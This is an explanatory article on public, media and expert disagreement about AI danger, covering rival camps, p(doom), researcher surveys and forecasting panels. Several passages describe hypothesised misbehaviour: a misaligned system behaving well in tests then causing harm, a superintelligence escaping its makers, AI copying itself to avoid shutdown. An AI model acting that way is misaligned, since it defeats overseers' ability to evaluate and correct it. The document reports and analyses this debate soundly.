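# Public and media polarisation over how dangerous AI is, and how it shapes reporting on AI risk

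## What are people disagreeing about when they disagree about AI danger?

Some warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) concern products already in use, such as chatbots that give false medical advice or software that treats job applicants unfairly. Others concern existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Researchers, executives, politicians and voters disagree about how seriously to take each kind of warning, and journalists have to report that disagreement to readers who mostly cannot check the claims.

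Much of the confusion arises because "how dangerous is AI?" combines four questions: how powerful AI will become and how soon, whether people can control it, which harms deserve the most attention now, and what governments and companies should do. Someone's answer to one of these questions is a poor guide to their answers to the others.

Marc Andreessen and Daniel Kokotajlo both expect AI to become enormously powerful, but they disagree about whether people will stay in control of it. Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that humanity is "poised for an intelligence takeoff". Kokotajlo left OpenAI and now works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation. When he co-wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in November 2025, his median date for AI that can do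 virtually everything people do, only faster and cheaper, was 2030. Andreessen gives no date, so their agreement on capability is loose. He believes people will always be the masters of technology, and that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work, could escape its makers if built in haste. He and five co-authors want to delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists their means as slowing research, forcing AI companies to be open, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

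### Four positions

Most of the public argument comes from people who hold one of four positions or a mixture of them. Scholars divide the debate in much the same way. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), a study of 57 interviews with AI professionals and millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, cites an earlier scheme of four narratives: existential risk, effective accelerationism, immediate societal risks, and balanced risks.

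Safety advocates, whom opponents call "doomers", hold that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that preventing it should come first. Prominent advocates include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Kokotajlo, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) states the case most starkly. They argue roughly that AI companies are trying to automate AI research and that, if they succeed, each generation of systems will help to build a better one (recursive self-improvement), so progress could outrun human understanding. They also argue that nobody yet knows how to reliably make an AI system's aims match human intentions, a problem researchers call alignment. A system with the wrong aims and more ability than its overseers could, on this view, behave well in tests and cause harm once nobody could stop it.

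Safety advocates disagree about the prospects for superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building it with anything like present techniques would lead to human extinction. Kokotajlo's group thinks disaster can be avoided. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox summarise, the United States and China agree to a verified deal to prevent runaway AI self-improvement and spend a decade working cautiously on alignment. Economic growth is still very rapid, so the plan is hardly hostile to technology.

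Present-harms critics hold that the damage AI does now, such as bias, surveillance and job loss, deserves the attention that extinction gets. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, in their paper on the "TESCREAL bundle", trace extinction talk to a family of older ideologies that includes transhumanism and longtermism. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a similar case in *AI going rogue?*, pointing to monopoly power, dependence on privately owned infrastructure, and AI-supported policing of vulnerable groups. These critics argue that focusing on hypothetical takeovers uses up regulators' limited time and money, and that portraying AI as an independent agent hides the people and companies who decide how to use it.

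Bareis and his co-authors support this with a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, in which they found bold claims with little to substantiate them. The finding deserves some caution because they searched only two academic databases, in September 2024, and they note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. A safety advocate could fairly reply that the review left out the strongest texts. Present-harms critics also care about safety in the ordinary engineering sense. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI technologists of using "existential" risk and talk of an arms race to discard long-established safety thresholds.

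Accelerationists hold that faster AI development does more good than harm and that fear of AI is the greater danger. Their best-known text is Andreessen's manifesto, which lists "Beff Jezos", the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon, among its "patron saints". Andreessen argues that growth comes only from population, natural resources and technology. Populations are shrinking in developed countries and resources are limited, which leaves technology. Since intelligence drives technology, he writes, AI could speed up progress against disease, accidents and poverty, and any delay means preventable deaths. He thinks excessive precaution held back nuclear power and warns against repeating the mistake. Fortune (2023) objected that the manifesto is full of straw men, asking who was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine and what about the lives AI could end. Andreessen does leave out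 any deaths from moving too fast when he counts those caused by delay.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the normal-technology view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean trivial. They mainly argue that a new AI method takes a long time to affect society, because someone must turn it into a product, people must adopt the product, and organisations must rearrange their work around it. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign them. In 2024, the finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI made headlines, but that use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

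Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no organisation would hand important decisions to a system that had not proved itself on smaller ones. In their example, a robot that stole paperclips because it was told to fetch them quickly would soon be sent back to be fixed. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem, and they expect inequality, job losses and concentrated power to matter more than catastrophe. Safety advocates dispute nearly every step of this argument. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* denies that advanced AI would spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that control without alignment would be enough.

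The journalist Derek Thompson accepts half of the normal-technology view. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he agrees that AI's effects on employment look gradual so far, but he wants the government to have extraordinary powers over the release of dangerous models, because new abilities can surprise even the models' developers. Replying in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers need not wait for slow organisational change. They base their case instead on resilience, meaning defences spread across society. They argue that restricting access worked tolerably for nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, and that AI has no comparable bottleneck.

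### Why the positions do not form a line

It is tempting to arrange these people from most to least worried. The arrangement breaks down as soon as the four questions come apart.

| Position | Capability | Control | Priorities | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates | Superintelligence, perhaps within a decade | Nobody yet knows how to keep it | Preventing catastrophe | Slow or halt the most advanced development |
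| Present-harms critics | Forecasts of superintelligence lack scientific support | Companies need controlling more than machines do | Bias, surveillance, job loss, corporate power | Regulate existing systems and their owners |
| Accelerationists | A takeoff, and the sooner the better | People remain masters of their tools | Disease, poverty and the other costs of delay | Clear away obstacles to development |
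| Normal-technology view | Large effects, spread over decades | Achievable with ordinary safeguards | Inequality, job loss, weakened institutions | Build resilience and keep AI widely available |

Safety advocates agree with accelerationists about AI's capabilities, and with present-harms critics that companies need restraint today. Present-harms critics and accelerationists both reject extinction talk, but for opposite reasons. Andreessen rejects it because it leads to restrictions on companies, while the critics reject it because they think it distracts governments from imposing the right ones. Andreessen's list of enemy ideas includes "existential risk" and "tech ethics", so he opposes both safety advocates and present-harms critics.

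Even participants lose track of what they disagree about. Bareis and colleagues place Andreessen, Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom together in a "Longtermist movement", and credit Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance with helping to bring existential risk into American policymaking. Andreessen's manifesto makes this account hard to accept, at least as a description of what he wants. To people focused on present harms, those who expect superintelligence may look alike whether they dread it or welcome it.

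The differences matter for policy because a remedy for one danger can worsen another. Limiting powerful AI to a few licensed companies would make it easier to supervise, which helps if the threat is superintelligence, but it would also increase the danger of concentrated power. Releasing models openly would spread power more widely but make supervision harder. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that compromise is unlikely to work.

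Some measures avoid the dilemma. In the Asterisk essay, Kokotajlo and two of his colleagues agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not run critical systems on its own, and that companies should face independent audits and protect whistleblowers. They also agreed on some forecasts, including that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That forecast now looks wrong, because in 2026 AI systems proved several long-open results in mathematics. The proofs are stronger evidence against the forecast than against the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, had already written that a sudden breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their thesis, which concerns how slowly society absorbs new abilities. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if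 AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

### How the argument left specialist circles

Bostrom, then at Oxford, gave the extinction argument its standard form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a machine much cleverer than people might pursue a goal harmful to them and be impossible to stop. That year Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat". In 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a connection critics later held against the institute. For most of the next eight years, the subject interested mainly specialists.

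ChatGPT's release in November 2022 brought the debate to a wider public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky thought this too weak, and wrote in *TIME* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, said in a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of leading AI companies signed it. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, echoed the statement before the European Parliament that September. Andreessen published his manifesto a month later.

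The next year, people fought over SB 1047, a California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. It would have required safety tests and made large developers liable for catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that an organised sceptical camp formed during this dispute, and that many of its members were scholars who thought the state was exceeding its authority, alongside companies with an interest in the outcome.

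In April 2025, Kokotajlo's team published *AI 2027*, a rapid-takeoff scenario that Vance read. *AI as Normal Technology* followed two weeks later, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out in September. By the end of the year, tens of thousands of people had signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

By 2026, more of the pressure was coming from inside the industry. Employees of leading AI companies signed a statement that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described in his newsletter as a request for the US to help them pace AI progress. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the signatures, lists 1,134 by 28 July, 267 of them anonymous. In September, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic exposed millions of people to discussion of the odds of extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

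### What p(doom) means

Many of those readers had not seen the term "p(doom)" before. It means a person's own estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, usually extinction. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(A) is the probability of an event A. Speakers often don't say which event they mean or over what period.

The figures Axios collected are hard to compare because they cover different outcomes and timeframes. Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave more than 10%, but for extinction within a decade. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. Amodei's figure is the highest of the three, but he is not necessarily the most pessimistic.

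Two people can give the same probability and still disagree widely about the danger. Suppose Anna and Ben each say 10%. Anna means extinction within ten years. Ben means any AI catastrophe this century, if someone builds superintelligence. If Ben thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will, and that half of such catastrophes would kill everyone, his estimate for extinction by this route is 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, over a period about seven times as long as Anna's. If Anna's risk instead continued at 10% in every decade, it would reach 52% after seventy years (1 − 0.9⁷). She may well reject that extrapolation, because many safety advocates expect the danger to peak when superintelligence first arrives, so an interviewer would have to ask what she expects after the first ten years.

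People also disagree about whether such numbers mean anything. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there are neither past cases of AI catastrophe nor a precise model of it, which leaves only personal judgements that vary by orders of magnitude. They also distinguish uncertainty about facts that are already fixed from uncertainty about future events. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was already going to hit or miss, and further measurement settled which. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade mostly reflects events that have not yet happened. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment is like the asteroid, since research could show that the true risk is zero, and they call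 it "speculative" for that reason.

The AI Futures Project objects to classing some risks as speculative and then giving them low priority. The asteroid example seems to support this objection, because astronomers kept measuring until they knew the answer instead of dismissing a 2% chance of impact. Narayanan and Kapoor also want policymakers to reduce uncertainty, so the practical disagreement is about how many restrictions to accept while the research goes on.

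### Three kinds of polarisation

Writers on AI often call the debate polarised. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for arguments among strategists, while Bareis and colleagues use it for public controversy. Political scientists distinguish three kinds of polarisation, and the invented numbers below show how each can occur without the others.

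Issue polarisation happens when opinions move towards opposite ends of a scale. For example, 100 people might rate AI's danger from 0 to 10, with 60 answering 5, 20 answering 4 and 20 answering 6. If 50 answer 1 and 50 answer 9 some years later, the average is still 5, but the standard deviation, a measure of spread, has risen from about 0.6 to 4.

Partisan sorting means that opinions come to line up with party or ideology, whether or not they grow more extreme. In a group of 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans, for example, 25 people in each party might consider AI a serious danger. If those numbers later become 40 Democrats and 10 Republicans, the gap between the parties grows from zero to 60 percentage points, but the total is still 50, so the group as a whole is no more worried than before.

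Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of people on the other side. Pollsters often measure it with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The gap between how warmly people rate their own side and the other side can widen without anyone changing their mind about AI. For example, if people who fear AI rate one another at 70 degrees, and their rating of people who don't fear it drops from 60 to 20, the gap widens from 10 degrees to 50.

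People often take evidence for one kind of polarisation as evidence for another. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, found marked polarisation among AI executives after ChatGPT appeared. This is closest to issue polarisation, but he studied only 14 texts and scored them for faith in technology as a solution to social problems, not for beliefs about danger. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article *The AI Doomers' Playbook* (2023) is an example of hostility towards people. It listed criteria for spotting an "AI doomer", including too much science fiction and a wish for money, and likened those who met them to doomsday cultists. But one article cannot show that dislike is spreading. To show that, researchers would have to ask people repeatedly what they think of AI and of their opponents.

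## How divided are AI researchers, and why?

About 3% of AI researchers name existential risk as their biggest worry about AI, but about half, or somewhat more, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or higher. Each figure comes from a survey of thousands of people. Extinction can look like a fringe concern in the field or a mainstream one, depending on which figure is cited.

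### A top worry and a probability

The lower figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at University College London. They emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 replies. One open question asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered it, 3.4% wrote about existential risk, making it the sixteenth most common of about fifty categories. The most common was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

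The higher figure comes from an older survey, for which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Between 5 and 24 October 2023, 2,778 answered, a response rate of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the results in January 2024, and a journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues followed in October 2025. Nearly all respondents were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist one day. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean 9%, and 58% of respondents gave it at least 5%.

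Both results can be true because asking researchers for their top worry is different from asking them how likely extinction is. Suppose 100 researchers all think AI is nearly certain to spread misinformation, and 55 of them also see at least a 5% chance of extinction. If asked for their single greatest worry, 52 of those 55 may name misinformation and only three extinction. Conversely, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may still name it first because so much would be lost.

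The same pattern appears within a single survey by AI Impacts. Of the 1,345 respondents who rated eleven possible harms, 86% said that false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. In Grace and colleagues' ranking of the harms by extreme concern, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh. Yet respondents drawn from the same sample gave extinction-level outcomes a median probability of 5%.

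The 3% figure therefore can't show that researchers are unconcerned about extinction, although the UCL team sometimes presents it that way. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". Karanam, who sorted most of the replies, acknowledges that a larger group wrote about controlling or aligning advanced AI. The team counted those replies separately, as "alignment and control" (4.0%), and put a further 1.0% under "disempowerment". AI Impacts' questions about extinction would have covered many of the same concerns. The three categories together make up at most 8.4% of replies (some replies fell into more than one), which would put them just ahead of jobs. But a fair comparison would also merge related categories for other worries, and nearly 25% of replies mentioned some kind of misuse, overuse or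 uncritical use.

### How much the wording matters

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take AI Impacts' survey after reading the questions. He objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will arrive, which not every researcher believes. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that at least one survey should establish whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern.

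That reply defends the topic but doesn't address the assumption. The wording of the other questions addresses it better. Besides the question about five outcomes, each respondent received one of three questions, chosen at random, about AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". None of the three mentions high-level machine intelligence.

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
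|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment because people cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

If the assumption had inflated the estimates, the first row should have the highest share of high estimates, but it has the lowest. Dietterich's broader complaint still stands, because every version raises extinction and asks respondents to put a number on it. None explains how extinction would happen, an omission that Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complained about.

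The table also gives a reason not to take any of the numbers too literally. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances of any kind. Yet the median estimate was 10% for the former and 5% for the latter. Different people answered the two questions, but they were assigned at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. Naming a cause probably raised the estimate by making extinction easier to picture.

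Forecasts of dates were even less stable. Respondents as a group gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the date was 2116. Grace and colleagues also mention an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Some first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower than the others' by a factor of nearly a million, enough to turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million.

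In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, Grace doubts that this effect explains the survey's results. A respondent who meant 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject also gave somewhat higher numbers than the rest, although they presumably had more practice with small probabilities. These points are reasonable, but nobody seems to have repeated Karger's experiment on AI researchers.

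CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses a die to explain why similar questions can have different numerical answers. Suppose you know that one side has a star on it, and that three other sides might have one. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, 1/6 is a sensible answer, because you are sure of only one side. If they ask whether a star could come up, 4/6 is sensible too. The gap between the two numbers reflects how much you don't know, and a single figure for p(doom) doesn't show this gap. CSET's researchers therefore prefer to report both numbers, which they call Belief and Plausibility.

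In a 2022 survey of people who had published at computational linguistics conferences, 36% of the 327 respondents agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. A bare yes-or-no question is even cruder, because a researcher who puts the risk at 5% could honestly answer either way. Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025) answered the question in the title of *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, and three of the five said no.

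### Who answers

Most researchers invited to take these surveys don't respond. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for their UCL survey, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%, because they count different people. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 began the survey (7.6%), 5,318 finished it (5.3%) and 4,260 remained in the analysis (4.3%). Unlike the UCL survey, AI Impacts' own survey paid its respondents. It also had higher response rates, with 15% of those invited entering at least one answer and 14% reaching the end.

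A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who don't reply think differently from those who do. In the worst case, if everyone who ignored the AI Impacts survey would have answered below 5%, the share giving 5% or more would fall from 58% to under 10%. Nothing suggests that the bias is close to that large. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The best evidence is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. The result therefore can't be due to committed safety advocates replying in large numbers.

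It is harder to rule out that sceptics stayed away, as Dietterich did. In AI Impacts' 2024 round, twelve people used a link to explain why they were refusing, and two of them wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Twelve replies out of tens of thousands of invitations are weak evidence either way. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also pointed out that the six venues left out the main AI ethics conferences, which probably attract many critics concerned with AI's present harms. The UCL sample was broader and included social scientists who study AI and scientists who only use it, which may be another reason extinction came up so rarely.

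Critics suspect the motives of both organisations. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. O'Donovan and colleagues openly favour the normal-technology view and think that asking researchers for probabilities hides their uncertainty. Each team chose a question that suited its interests, though this doesn't invalidate the answers.

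### Newer forecasts

The survey data are also getting old. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), Kauk asked 241 language models one of the AI Impacts questions and still compared their answers with researchers' answers from 2023. Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results of the 2024 round were coming soon.

Expert panels give more recent figures, though their organisers choose the members instead of sampling a whole field. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make monthly forecasts. Arvind Narayanan, who helped formulate the normal-technology view, co-authored the paper. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the answers from the panel's ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Members estimated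 the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people then alive die within five years.

The experts estimated the chance of catastrophe under two scenarios. If AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, the median estimate was 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures were 1% and 10%. The same experts, using the same definition of catastrophe, thus gave estimates for 2100 that differed by a factor of five depending on how capable they assumed AI would be. Two researchers might therefore agree completely about how dangerous any given system would be, but give very different values of p(doom) because they expect AI to reach different levels of capability.

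The panel was more worried about smaller disasters. The median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median was 70% for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, even though they had been much less worried than AI experts about extinction in a 2022 tournament. In that tournament, the median superforecaster saw a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert saw a 3% chance.

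A study with a different kind of expert panel produced more alarming headlines in June 2026. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that 272 experts from 37 countries considered 24 categories of risk. For each category, they estimated the chances of five levels of harm, from minor to catastrophic. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that the experts thought 18 of the 24 were each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody acts to reduce the risks. With practical safeguards, the number fell to five. But the researchers counted as a catastrophe anything from more than $100 billion in financial losses to more than a million deaths or the global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The Forecasting Research Institute used the same $100 billion as the threshold for its smaller kind of disaster. The two panels' figures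 therefore measure different dangers, and neither panel's figures measure the chance of extinction.

### Are there two camps?

Many AI researchers seem to be uncertain themselves, rather than split into two opposing camps. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Researchers had not been moving towards opposite extremes either. The median estimate for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, which suggests fewer very high estimates. Respondents did disagree about how fast AI should progress. A slower pace would make 35% most optimistic, the current pace 27% and a faster pace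 39%.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) argues that experts do fall into two camps. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 replies, about 10%. Two-thirds of those who gave their occupation were academics. Respondents rated nine statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and Field looked at which answers went together.

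People who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always turn off a system that behaved badly. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. Others expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe, which Field calls the view of AI as an uncontrollable agent. The first group also wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive sooner. AGI here means AI that does science better than the best human scientists.

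These clusters of opinion don't show that every expert belongs to one side. Field reports that 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (77% in the detailed results), while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want competent people to look into it. The sharpest contrasts in the data are between AI safety researchers and everyone else, but the sample contained only about ten safety researchers. Field remarks that the online debate has begun to turn tribal, but did not measure whether experts dislike one another.

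### Eight weeks of argument

A long conversation should reduce disagreement between experts if they disagree because they have never properly heard the other side. The Forecasting Research Institute organised such a conversation in April and May 2023 and published the results in March 2024. It recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The eleven concerned participants were all subject experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

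The two groups read, debated online and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned participants. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public were paying to AI risk after GPT-4 came out, rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

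Misunderstanding was not the problem, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Nor did they disagree about whether powerful AI was coming. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They parted over what would happen next:

- how long AI would take to far surpass people in every field that matters;
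- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction;
- whether killing every human being would remain difficult even for an advanced AI;
- how well society would respond to the danger.

The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045. The groups nearly agreed on the chance of some very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery, over the next thousand years. The sceptics put it at 30% and the concerned group at 40%.

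The institute also looked for "cruxes", which are questions that will be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates most. In one of its examples, a sceptic starts at 1% and sees a 20% chance that some warning sign will appear. If the sign appears, the sceptic's estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.41%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is still 1% (0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41), because anyone who expected their estimate to move in one direction should already have moved it. A fairly informative question can triple a sceptic's estimate and still leave it far below 20%.

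One of the strongest cruxes was whether an independent evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Progress in many AI abilities and near-term economic effects, both much debated, were even weaker cruxes.

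Much of the remaining disagreement came from each side's starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. The study selected its 22 participants because they disagreed, so it doesn't show how common either outlook is, but it is strong evidence that careful, well-informed people can continue to disagree widely.

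### Where LeCun and Yampolskiy part ways

Field cites a p(doom) of 99% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and one below 1% for Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first posted in December 2025) examines the reasoning behind such positions. The researchers used several language models to read transcripts of 493 Lex Fridman podcast episodes, released between 2018 and 2026, and extract the premises behind each guest's conclusions about AI. The models sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values, then compared those of optimists and pessimists to find which ones clashed.

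LeCun argued on the podcast that AI would improve gradually, giving people time to develop countermeasures. If someone built an AI to manipulate you, your AI assistant would block it much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also said that new techniques would spread quickly through the industry and nobody would keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He said it would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more while rewriting itself, and that there would be no second chance if a failure caused extinction.

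Koçak and colleagues trace this clash to three disagreements: whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a disastrous failure by one of them, and whether the long history of countermeasures against new technologies applies to a disaster that happens only once. The two men differ on four other points, all of which follow from the first disagreement. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, so the clash does not come from a difference in values.

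In 7,477 pairings of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, 40% of the underlying disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about facts and 11% about values. Facts had a smaller share of the disagreements than of the premises, where they made up 39%. These results agree well with the Forecasting Research Institute's findings, and they are mildly encouraging, since evidence can change a forecast more easily than a moral commitment.

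The method compares what people say about the same risk, so it will mostly miss the disagreement between present-harms critics and safety advocates. Almost everyone in both groups wants to avoid extinction, but they disagree about which risks to prioritise. One podcaster also chose all the guests, and what they say on air may not be what convinced them.

### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

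Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" fairly well or better, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. It is the idea that intelligent systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The respondents who knew least about such concepts were also the least worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the others.

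The same figures would appear if people who were already worried about AI were more likely to read about AI safety. Someone who thinks machines might resist being switched off has more reason to look up instrumental convergence than someone who finds the idea silly. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship, so they were bound to be both highly concerned and familiar with the vocabulary. The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was also weak, at −0.23, which means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

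Field also ran a small experiment. Respondents rated the nine statements, read a short, randomly chosen text and rated the statements again. Three of the texts warned about powerful technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to show that the reading had any effect. Only 87 people completed the experiment, so each text had about 22 readers, and a few minutes' reading is a poor test of what a semester's study might do.

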